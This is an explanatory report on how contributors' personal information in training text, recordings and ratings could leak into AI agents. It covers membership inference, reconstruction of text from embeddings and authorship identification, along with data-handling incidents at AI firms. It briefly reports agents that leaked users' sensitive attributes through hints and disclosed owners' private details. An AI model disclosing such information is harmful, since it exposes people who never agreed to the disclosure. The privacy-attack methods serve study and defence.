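# Privacy leakage from human-written training text into the behaviour of AI agents

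## What is language-grounded training, and what counts as a privacy leak from it?

Language-grounded training is a family of methods that use human language (descriptions, instructions, explanations or ratings) to shape what an AI agent learns to do. An agent is a program that takes actions in an environment to achieve a goal. The language comes from paid crowdworkers, contractors, employees and ordinary users, all of whom this report calls "contributors". Developers want it because it contains knowledge that an agent would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. But contributors also include facts about themselves and others, and an agent trained on their writing may later reveal some of those facts through what it says or does.

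Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) raised this concern at the end of *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, although their study contained almost nothing private. Their experiment is small enough to follow from the first crowdworker to the trained agent.

### The tile experiment

The agent plays on a 4×4 board where each of the 16 tiles is red or white. The game starts with one red tile showing and the other 15 covered, and the agent uncovers tiles one at a time until it has found every red one. It earns 1 point for a red tile, loses 1 for a white tile, gains 5 for the last red tile and loses 2 for picking a tile that is already open. An agent that has played many boards can learn which patterns are likely and so waste fewer moves on a new board. Researchers call this kind of learning across a family of tasks meta-learning.

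Kumar and colleagues wanted boards that people find natural. They showed 272 participants boards with one tile covered, asked what colour would fit "a very simple rule", and passed each answer on to the next participant, who faced a different covered tile. After many rounds they kept the 500 most probable boards. They then trained a small neural network on the statistics of those boards to generate a control set, which was similar in features such as the number of red tiles but was not made from human choices. People did better on the human boards. An ordinary agent did better on the machine-made boards even though it had trained only on the human ones, so what it learned was evidently different from what people know.

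Language was the proposed remedy. A separate group of participants each described 25 boards in words, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, and each board received 9 to 12 descriptions. That works out at 4,500 to 6,000 short texts from roughly 200 people, for a total cost of $1,844. A language model called RoBERTa then converted each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The agent never reads the descriptions. While it learns to play, it also has to guess the embedding that belongs to the board in front of it, and training minimises a combined loss:

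L = L_PPO(θ) + c_task · L_task(ψ̂, ψ)

L is the total loss that training tries to minimize. L_PPO is the loss from Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measures only how well the agent plays for reward. θ stands for the agent's adjustable parameters. ψ (psi) is the embedding of the description, and ψ̂ is the agent's guess at it, which also depends on θ. L_task is the mean squared error between ψ and ψ̂. The weight c_task sets how much a bad guess counts relative to bad play, and a search over settings gave a value of about 0.49. The guess and the choice of tile use the same inner layers of the network, so adjusting those layers to improve the guess also changes how the agent plays.

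Agents trained this way with human descriptions did better than the ordinary agent on the human boards and worse on the machine-made ones. The drop shows that the effect was selective, because a general improvement would have raised both scores. Synthetic descriptions, which listed the row and column of every red tile, did not have this effect, and agents trained with them still did better on the machine-made boards.

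The same contrast appeared when Kumar and colleagues replaced text with computer programs that draw the boards. DreamCoder, the system that wrote the programs, could in one version save recurring pieces of code as new commands, much as a person says "U shape" instead of listing seven tiles. Programs with these learned abstractions made agents more human-like. With programs limited to the basic commands, the gap between human and machine-made boards was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

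The benefit seems to come from abstraction, and human authorship may not be essential. Kumar and colleagues deliberately made their synthetic text as literal as possible, and they acknowledge that synthetic descriptions with the right abstractions could work as well. This matters for privacy because text that no person wrote about their own life has less to leak. However, it is hard to know in advance which abstractions to include, and crowdsourcing avoids the need to know.

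In the paper's broader impact statement, Kumar and colleagues write that before anyone scales the approach up massively, there must be a conversation about careful checks to "prevent leakage of private information in downstream agent behaviors". Their own data posed little danger because they had anonymised the participants, and the texts dealt only with coloured squares and contained no identifying content. The experiment shows that contributors' words can change how an agent acts, but they did not test whether personal information could leak into its behaviour in the same way.

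### Other ways in which language trains agents

Most agents today are built on a pretrained language model rather than trained from scratch on a few thousand descriptions. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, usually by predicting the next word. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Whereas the tile agent had to match a numerical summary of a description, a model trained on next-word prediction achieves its lowest loss on a sentence by predicting exactly those words in that order.

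Agents can also be trained by imitation. A contributor performs a task, on a computer or by steering a robot arm, and the recording goes into the training set with an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". The model learns to output the recorded actions when it receives the instruction and similar images. Developers largely use this method to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The contributor may supply only one line of text, but the training example also includes the recording, which may be a video of somebody's kitchen.

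Agents also learn from ratings. In *PrivacyAlign*, an unusually full example, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people pairs of messages that an agent might send and asked which was better, whether either one leaked sensitive information, and why. They collected 3,516 annotations with written reasons. In one version of the method, a language model uses those reasons when it scores the agent's new attempts, and the scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The rater's words therefore affect the agent only through a number, which conveys much less information about them than next-word prediction would.

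Ratings can bring more text into training than the rater intends, though. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) quoted OpenAI terms under which a user who pressed thumbs up or thumbs down could release the entire conversation for training, even after opting out of training in general. One product may combine all of these routes. If an agent outputs a stranger's phone number, an investigator cannot tell from the output alone whether the number came from pretraining, a demonstration or a rated chat.

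### Personal data, memorisation and extraction

Only some traces of a contributor are a privacy matter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is personal data?* gives names, addresses and health records as examples. A person can also be identified indirectly, through a location or a combination of traits, so data can still be personal after the name is deleted. The definition looks stable for now, because EU member states want to keep it in the current talks on simplifying the regulation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

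In the tile task, the description "a U shape in the lower left" isn't about any person. But a participant's comment that the pattern looked like their scar from an operation last March would be personal data if anyone could work out who the participant was.

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training examples, beyond the general pattern they share with others. It is hard to distinguish from general learning, because a model that completes "2 + 2 =" may have learned to add rather than memorised that example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation using data compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help. The method counts the bits needed to encode a text with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language, and then with both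 the reference model and the trained model. The paper calls the difference unintended memorisation. Suppose a contributor's sentence takes 120 bits with the reference model alone and 80 with both. The trained model then holds 40 bits about that sentence that general knowledge does not explain.

Extraction means recovering the content of training examples from a model, typically by feeding it well-chosen inputs. Many studies count a text as memorised if they can get the model to produce it. Morris and colleagues object that, with enough effort, people can get a language model to produce almost any string. The objection also applies to personal data. If an agent guesses that a user with a glucose monitor has diabetes, the guess may be correct and unwelcome, but it is a leak from training only if the agent got the fact from its training data.

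### Membership inference and how to score it

Membership inference means determining whether a particular example was in the training data, a much less demanding goal than extraction. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model and, depending on a coin flip, gives the attacker either an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must then say whether the example was from the training set. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a simple attack is to answer "member" whenever the example's loss is below a threshold.

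Even a yes or no answer about membership can disclose private information. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where membership by itself discloses the diagnosis. Attackers can also use membership tests in extraction, to separate real training text from plausible text that was not in the training data.

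Two numbers summarise how well such a test works. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the test scores a random training example above a random non-training example. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of training examples the test catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only a fixed share of non-training examples.

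Suppose a test scores 1,000 descriptions that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not. Of the training descriptions, 100 are so odd that they score above everything else, while the other 900 score just like the non-training descriptions. A randomly chosen training description has a 10% chance of being odd, in which case it always scores higher than a randomly chosen non-training description. Otherwise it scores higher half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 that guessing would give. But at a threshold that 50 of the 1,000 non-training descriptions pass, a false-positive rate of 5%, all 100 odd descriptions pass too, as do 45 of the other 900. The true-positive rate is 14.5%, nearly three times the 5% that guessing would give. Even a threshold strict enough to exclude every non-training description would expose 100 people's text.

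This is why Carlini and colleagues argue against relying on averages. The low-loss attack was right 60% of the time on an image classifier they trained, but it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that correctly classifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random on the rest is worse for the people concerned, although its average success rate is only 50.05%. The detection rate at a low false-positive rate is more relevant to contributors, because whoever wrote the odd description is not protected by the safety of the other 900. Many studies nevertheless report only AUC, and a low AUC is weak evidence that everyone is safe.

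What the test counts as one example also matters. *AudioTrace* (2026), a study of models that process sound, gives each recording a single score, however many training examples were derived from it. In the tile experiment, one participant wrote 25 descriptions. An attacker could ask whether a given description was in the training set, or whether that participant took part at all. The second question may be easier to answer, because the attacker can combine weak signals from all 25 descriptions.

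### Leaks from training and leaks from context

An agent can also reveal personal information that was never in its training data. For example, an agent given access to someone's mailbox to book a hotel might pass on a detail that the hotel did not need to know. This is a leak from context. A leak from training occurs when an agent reveals information about a person because it was in the training data. Such a leak can reach people who have no connection with that person, since every copy of the model has the same parameters. A developer can stop a context leak by withholding the mailbox or filtering the outgoing message, but deleting a contributor's file after training does not change the trained model.

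Leaks from context are currently easier to demonstrate. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) told assistants to protect their users' privacy. Three leading models named a sensitive attribute, such as a health condition, in under 1% of cases, but in 16 to 25% of cases a second model could still infer it from hints in the replies, such as a request for a low-sodium meal. Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have the wrong priorities. In their survey of 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025, 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats, and leaks by agents shared the remaining 8% with two other problems.

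A privacy leak from training can look the same from outside as a leak of information the agent picked up in use. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with their owners' Twitter accounts. The agents resembled their owners in topics, values and style, and 34.6% of them disclosed sensitive information about the owner. Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agents picked up from chats and from files on the owner's computer, rather than to training on data about the owner.

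One way to test whether an agent revealed something from its training or from its context is to clear the context. Anything it still reveals with an empty memory and no files must come from its parameters or from a guess. To tell which, an investigator would have to compare the agent with one trained in the same way but without the person's text. A chat starts as context, but if the provider later trains on the log, anything the next model reveals from it is a leak from training.

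## What personal information do people put into text and recordings made for training agents?

Companies now collect real conversations, real work files and recordings of people's screens, which contain far more personal information than the descriptions in the tile experiment did. Some of it is about the contributors, and some is about people who have never heard of the project. Most of the documented cases come from journalists and lawsuits. They show what companies collect and store, but none shows an agent revealing it.

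### Names, contact details and worker IDs

A company that pays people to train models has to keep records of who they are. In 2025, Scale AI, which hires contractors to write and rate training material, had some of these records in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that spreadsheets included contractors' personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files covered pay disputes and listed the names of contractors the company had banned by mistake.

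A breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, may have exposed more sensitive records. Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, 2026). Its own notice attributed the attack to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that at least seven class actions followed within weeks. In one complaint, summarised in the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, the plaintiffs allege that the intruders took about 211 GB of candidate records, including résumés and Social Security numbers, and about 3 TB of video and identity checks. They also allege that monitoring tools took screenshots on contractors' own devices. None of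 these sources reports that a court has tested the claims.

An exposed data store is a different failure from a model that reveals its training data. Whoever opened the Scale AI spreadsheets read the company's saved files directly, without using a model. A contractor's Social Security number cannot leak from training if it is stored only in a payroll database. The two failures are connected only because the same companies hold both personnel records and training data, and a careless export can move a column from one to the other.

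Crowdwork platforms give each contributor a code, called a worker ID, which researchers often keep in the dataset in place of a name. This is pseudonymisation, because turning the code back into a person requires separately stored information, here the platform's account list. But the code still links everything that one contributor wrote. Remarks about a home town and an unusual job might each fit thousands of people, but together they might fit only one. A developer can easily leave the ID out of the text that the model reads. If the developer deletes it altogether, however, there is no simple way to find a contributor's texts when that person later asks for their removal.

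Contributors' writing style can also identify them, even when they write nothing about themselves. People differ in vocabulary, spelling and punctuation, and these habits remain after names and IDs are removed, so someone with other samples of a person's writing may be able to match them to that person's training text.

### What people tell chatbots

When a provider trains on chatbot conversations, the chatbot's users become contributors, and they tend to disclose much more than crowdworkers with an assigned task. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that four contractors who reviewed conversations for Meta told Business Insider in 2025 that people gave its chatbots their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The contractors worked through two outside platforms, Alignerr and Outlier, so people outside Meta's own staff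 read these details, which nobody had redacted. Four people's accounts are too few to establish how common such disclosures are.

OpenAI runs a similar operation with more filtering. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents and real prompts, reports that hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's answers. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several generated replies. The summary is a separate privacy risk. If the user has asked how to tell their employer about a diagnosis, an accurate summary may repeat the diagnosis in a new text, which a filter applied to the original conversation would not catch.

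OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors and first passes the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which should detect and remove personal information. The company acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through, and its description of the filter lists uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references among the things it can miss. For example, the phrase "my sister, the one who was in the news after the crash" could identify someone, but it has no recognisable format as a phone number does. Cox also found that the contractors' dashboard sometimes shows a "user memories summary", an overview of what the person has used ChatGPT for before. In some cases it includes where they may live, so contractors can see personal details even when the question itself is harmless.

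Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, so they evidently did not expect a human to read it. Anthropic confirmed to the same outlet that it also uses human review to improve its models. We can't tell from this how much of the conversation text is used directly for training and how much only helps contractors produce ratings, which is a less revealing use.

### Other people's information in work files

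Companies also want examples of professional work, and a person's work usually involves other people. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload files from their current or past jobs. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026), OpenAI ran the project with Handshake AI, a training-data firm, and asked for the actual files, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and code repositories, rather than summaries. Each submission consisted of a request, such as a manager's instructions, and the work the contractor produced in response.

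The request is usually written by someone other than the contractor who uploads it. A manager who emailed instructions to an employee in 2023 did not agree to have them uploaded, and neither did any client or patient who appears in the finished document. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information before uploading, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that this puts a lot of trust in contractors to decide what is confidential. Brown was talking about trade secrets, but personal data may be harder to judge. Nearly everyone would know to delete the names from a five-person clinic's staff rota, but fewer people would notice that the job titles still identify everyone.

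The project's stated purpose was to compare AI systems with human professionals, and an evaluation set doesn't have to be used for training. If OpenAI keeps these files out of training, no agent can leak them from there. But companies that want realistic office tasks for training would have to ask for the same kind of material, and would have the same difficulty removing personal information from it. OpenAI also accepted invented examples if they were realistic, which avoids much of the problem. It dropped the idea of acquiring data from companies that had closed down, over concerns about whether anyone could fully remove the personal information.

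### Screen recordings

A recording captures whatever is on the screen, even if it is unrelated to the task. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained models to predict what a person will do next on a device. Their main dataset covers a month of phone use by 20 people, with 1.9 million screenshots from 1,800 hours of screen time. The participants had no assigned tasks, so the software recorded their ordinary phone use. A vision-language model then used the screenshots to generate a caption for each action, such as opening a folder, so the dataset also includes text about the participants that they did not write.

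To test the captions, one of the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions on a computer. A published excerpt of eight consecutive actions shows them watching Australia play Zimbabwe at cricket, checking a dashboard of training runs, and going back to the match. In another published example, a researcher reads a set of paper reviews and the model predicts that they will message their co-authors on Slack to divide up the revisions. These details are harmless, but the same software would also record a message from a doctor, or messages from a friend who had not joined the study. Open-source projects such as OpenCUA also collect recordings of people's computer use, but their tasks are less likely to reveal people's private lives.

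The study also gives a reason why developers want to record so much. When two of the researchers compared captions with a hand-labelled account of the same sessions, captions written from screenshots alone won 49.6% of the comparisons. Adding mouse and keyboard events raised this to 85.8%, apparently because short bursts of typing are hard to see in screenshots. But recording keystrokes can also capture passwords. However, saving screenshots only around user actions cut storage from 295 MB to 76 MB with no loss of quality, so much of the original recording was unnecessary.

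In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of their screens. The aim was to improve models at tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to a memo described in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters story published by Khaleej Times. A spokesperson said that Meta would use the data only to train models, never to assess employees' performance, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content", but did not say which content the safeguards would exclude.

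Employees could not opt out at first. Their *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* complained that staff who asked about Meta's privacy reviews received no completed review, although Meta's processes required one for employee data. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that flyers calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several US offices in May. Employees also objected because Meta was about to cut roughly 10% of its staff, and many thought they were training their own replacements. More than 1,800 eventually signed the petition, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would pick up passwords, credit card details and immigration documents.

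In June, Meta made concessions that included letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes while they dealt with something sensitive. IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* attributes the changes to a memo responding to privacy concerns and complaints about battery life, written by Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the unit that builds Meta's models. Employees have to pause before something sensitive appears, but they can't predict when a colleague will send it. If two employees are chatting and only one pauses, the other's computer can still record the whole exchange.

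Later that month Meta suspended the programme, after an engineer found that people across the company could access the collected data. Tom's Hardware, citing screenshots obtained by Business Insider, lists private conversations, performance-related data, transcriptions and activity records among the exposed material. Meta told Business Insider that it had no sign of improper access by employees and was pausing the programme while it investigated, according to Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026).

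In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Declining would help protect employees, but their messages could still be recorded when a participating colleague has them open. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them. Outsiders therefore know that the company exposed the data internally, but cannot tell whether a model could reveal any of it.

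### How scraped web data compares

Most of the collections described so far are private, so outsiders cannot count the personal information in them. Web data is easier to audit. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets about 2.2 million times. The dataset is for image models rather than agents, but the audit is one of the more careful counts of personal information in training data.

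In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million samples. They used text recognition to read words inside the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal information, on those words and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the image text of 3.3 million samples. Many of its flags were false alarms. For instance, it flagged random strings of digits as account numbers. The researchers therefore used Presidio only to find candidates, which they checked by eye before counting anything.

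Those checks turned up credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and Social Security numbers. For résumés, the researchers followed a stricter procedure, starting with a keyword search that led to 3,634 images they could still download. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. They counted one as belonging to a real person only if they could find a public profile or news item with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title or graduation year. That left 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full dataset. The true number is probably higher, because many real people have no public profile to match.

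The résumés also contain other people's information. Some gave referees' contact details or children's birth dates, and one named the person's father. A job seeker might reasonably have chosen to publish their own career history, but could not make that choice for a referee. Publishing a résumé also does not mean agreeing to its use in training. Most of the résumés whose history the researchers could trace were online before 2022, when few people would have expected that use.

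CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring detected faces by default when someone downloads the images. To see what this missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed human faces, and the rest were drawings or errors. Scaled up, this means at least 100 million images in CommonPool contain faces that the blurring does not cover. Most of the missed faces are tiny and would be hard to recognise on their own, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a young child.

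Blurring also doesn't remove the details that cameras and phones often store inside an image file, and the download tool extracts these details. About 102,000 of the samples had a location field. In a random subset of these, 28.6% gave an exact latitude and longitude, and about 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had someone's full name in the file.

These rates do not apply to material that people produce for training. The 168 confirmed résumés amount to about one in 76,000 samples, since most images on the web show products, landscapes and other things rather than documents about people. In OpenAI's contractor project, by contrast, every upload was supposed to be a work document, and users may describe their own lives in chat logs. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that found personal information in conversations with ChatGPT and also encountered errors by automatic detectors.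 Counting personal information in instructions, demonstrations or ratings would require the same manual checking, and permission from the companies that hold most of this material.

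## How can one person's words affect what a trained agent does?

The imagined tile description compares a board to the participant's scar from an operation last March. It contains information about the shape that is useful to the agent, but also a fact about the participant's health. Whether the health fact can reach the finished agent depends on how training uses the sentence. The tile agent learns from an embedding of the sentence, a language model may learn to reproduce it word for word, and an agent that learns from ratings may receive only a number.

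### From a description to a tile

The sentence can first lose detail when RoBERTa converts it into an embedding of 768 numbers. The model was trained on pairs of texts with related meanings, which made embeddings more similar within each pair and less similar between pairs. This encourages the model to keep a text's meaning, but doesn't determine how much of the exact wording it keeps. The scar sentence is partly about surgery, so its embedding probably reflects that.

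The agent then has to predict this embedding from the board. Its first layers, called the encoder, turn the visible tiles into internal features. Kumar and colleagues sent these features both to the part of the network that chooses the next tile and to two extra layers that predict the embedding. Each board had 9 to 12 descriptions by different people, and nothing on the board indicates which one the agent will have to match. With mean squared error as the penalty, the best prediction is therefore the average of their embeddings. The scar sentence makes up only about a tenth of that average, which dilutes anything peculiar to it.

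The agent uses the same encoder to choose a tile, so learning to guess the embedding might lead it to treat the scar board as slightly more like other boards whose descriptions mentioned bodies, and so to try a different tile first. The two guessing layers are not used after training, and a developer can delete them. If they stay in a released model, anyone who has the model can read a 768-number guess for every board, which is far more detailed than a choice of tile.

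Researchers have tested parts of this chain separately. For the shared encoder, the closest study is *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025), in which Abascal, Berrios and colleagues trained encoders on data from many people, including celebrity photos and Stack Overflow posts. They then checked whether an outsider who sees only an encoder's outputs could tell whose data helped train it. The attacker looks for unusually close relationships among the outputs for one person's samples. The attack worked even with new samples from that person, and considerably better with the actual training samples. However, those people's data were the encoder's inputs, while the contributor's words in the tile task are only a target that the encoder helps to guess, which is probably a weaker connection.

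An encoder can learn more than its training goal requires. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that a network trained to classify faces by gender also learned to recognise race and individual identity. Information can also leak in the last step, from policy to visible behaviour. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, recovered floor plans from navigation agents that had trained on them, with no language involved. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the tile agent, or another agent trained in the same way, for leaks.

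### The limit set by the embedding

Even without such a test, information theory puts a ceiling on what the tile agent can reveal. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. According to the data-processing inequality, if Y depends on X only through an intermediate E, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; E)

Here X is the contributor's text, E is its embedding, and Y is everything an observer can learn from the agent's behaviour. If the embedding omits a detail of the text, neither training the agent nor observing it can recover that detail.

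In the tile task, the agent also sees the board, so its play could suggest a U shape even if the description had no influence. For a known board B, the inequality therefore becomes I(X; Y | B) ≤ I(X; E | B). The board contains nothing about an operation in March, so only the embedding could carry that fact to the agent. This argument would fail if the developers used the raw text anywhere else in training, for example to choose which boards to include.

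The more information an embedding loses, the lower the ceiling, but an embedding can hold far more information than a short sentence contains. One with 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, while a 100-character sentence at 8 bits per character takes up 800. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, assume that two texts share an embedding so rarely that an attacker can ignore the possibility. If so, an embedding nearly always identifies its text, and the inequality by itself rules out very little. How much leaks in practice then depends on how well someone can reconstruct the words from the numbers.

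### Reconstructing text from embeddings

Early attacks on text embeddings recovered words but not their order. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), Song and Raghunathan recovered 50 to 70% of the words in sentences from books. The method in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) produced whole sentences, but it could not recover exact specialist terms and worked better on everyday conversation than on questions about Wikipedia articles.

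Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues improved on this with a method called Vec2Text. One model guesses the text. The attacker embeds that guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and gives the difference to a second model, which proposes a better guess. They tested it on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. None of the first guesses was exactly right, but after 50 rounds of correction while tracking several candidates, 92% were. Longer texts are harder to recover, and with a different embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, the method recovered only 8% exactly.

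They also tested the method on hospital notes in which other researchers had inserted fake names where the real ones used to be. It recovered 89% of the full names but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Some errors were small enough to leave a person recognisable, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

Meaningless strings seem harder to recover from embeddings. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main result, with 94% exact recovery, and then tried the method on passwords from a real breach. With an OpenAI embedding model, they recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. With a model that produces 768-number embeddings, they recovered none, and they could not explain the difference. An attacker can use knowledge of language to fill gaps in a sentence, but not in a random string, so an embedding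 may protect a phone number better than a diagnosis. They also found that rounding the numbers in an embedding to 8 bits made reconstructions much worse without harming search. Retraining the attack on rounded embeddings might restore some of its accuracy, but they did not test this.

The newest figures come from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), which tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short tile description, and allowed only five rounds of correction. Ignoring capital letters, the attack exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from a current OpenAI embedding model, and 14.8% and 11.1% respectively from an older 768-number model. The study did not measure how often the attack would succeed without the embedding, so some of the success may come from predictable phrases such as "What are the symptoms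 of".

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews reconstruction methods that all require either some access to the embedding model or a set of texts with their embeddings. That requirement would be fairly easy to meet in the tile experiment, which used a publicly available model. The larger obstacle is that these attackers all had the embedding itself, while someone watching the tile agent sees only its moves, which come from a network that learned to guess an average. The recovery rates apply directly to a developer who stores or publishes embeddings in the belief that they are anonymous. For the agent's behaviour, they show only that embedding a text does not reliably remove its private details before training starts.

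### Identifying the writer from an embedding

An attacker may be able to identify a writer from an embedding without recovering the words. Song and Raghunathan trained a classifier on embeddings of 10 to 50 sentences from each of several hundred book authors, then used it to identify who wrote new sentences. It was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of analysing style.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested general-purpose models, not trained to recognise authors, on a harder task. For each text, a model ranked 21,808 others by how similar their embeddings were. With the best model, the top five included a text by the same author 25.8% of the time, whereas five random picks would almost never include one. A simple comparison of shared vocabulary reached 19.7%, so much of the signal may come from topic rather than style. The best score was 18.7% for texts of up to 10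 tokens, 22.0% for 11 to 100 tokens and 54.3% for more than 500. A single tile description is near the short end, but all 25 by one participant would together give an attacker far more text.

### How much a choice of tile can carry

The tile agent's output carries far less information than an embedding. One choice among 16 tiles carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A random ten-digit phone number is one of 10¹⁰ possibilities, so it takes log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits. The agent would therefore need at least nine moves (33.2 / 4 ≈ 8.3) to convey the number, all determined by the number alone. An agent that never picks an open tile has fewer choices each time, starting from 15, and would need ten moves. Ten moves allow 15 × 14 × … × 6 sequences, or about 10.9 billion, just over the 10 billion required.

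Real moves reveal much less about any contributor, because the agent chooses them to find red tiles. An observer would also have to work out which tiles correspond to which digits. An agent that writes text has neither limitation. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, a token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so three tokens can encode the phone number. Such an agent also normally writes digits, so an observer could read the number directly.

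Observing an agent repeatedly can reveal more information. Someone who can set up boards for the tile agent could record its first move on 500 of them, which raises the limit on what the moves can reveal to 2,000 bits, enough for 60 phone numbers. If the agent chooses at random according to learned probabilities, even repeating the same board helps the observer estimate those probabilities more precisely.

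Many sensitive facts also contain much less information than a phone number. Whether a particular person took part is a single bit, and identifying one of 200 participants takes 7.6 bits, which would fit into two moves. The capacity argument shows that a tile agent cannot give away a full phone number in a few moves, but it does not rule out membership inference.

### When a model imitates the text

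A language model can also train on the scar sentence directly, without an embedding in between. Software splits the text into tokens, normally without losing any information, and training raises the probability of each token given the ones before it. Suppose a contributor's text ends with a ten-digit phone number that the model has never seen. Before training, each digit has a probability of about 0.1, so the chance of producing the whole number is about one in ten billion. If training raises each probability to 0.9, someone who supplies the preceding words has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of getting the number.

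Models don't memorise most of their training text. One pass over an example usually changes a model's probabilities only slightly, later examples may reverse the change, and the model has a limited number of parameters. However, *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that researchers can measure only what known methods get a model to output. The model may store more than that, so failing to extract a text doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored it.

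The effect of a personal detail also depends on whether it is in a prompt or a response. When developers fine-tune a model on prompts and responses, it learns to produce the response that a contributor wrote for a given prompt. This makes the model more likely to write a detail that appears in the response, while a detail in the prompt serves mainly as a cue. The written instruction is also a cue for robots that learn from demonstrations. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that these robots' movements can still reveal which demonstrations were in the training data.

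### When the contributor only gives a rating

A rater who prefers reply A to reply B supplies one bit. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then trains the agent to produce replies with high scores. The rater's name and words are not part of this training unless the developer also uses written reasons, as in the PrivacyAlign study.

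One rater's consistent preference can affect what a trained agent does, especially when there are few raters. Suppose one of only five raters always marks down replies that suggest wine with dinner. The agent may learn to stop suggesting wine, and someone who knows the raters might guess why. With thousands of raters, one person's preference would normally disappear in the average. Hartmann and colleagues list the exposure of raters' preferences as a possible privacy risk but do not measure it.

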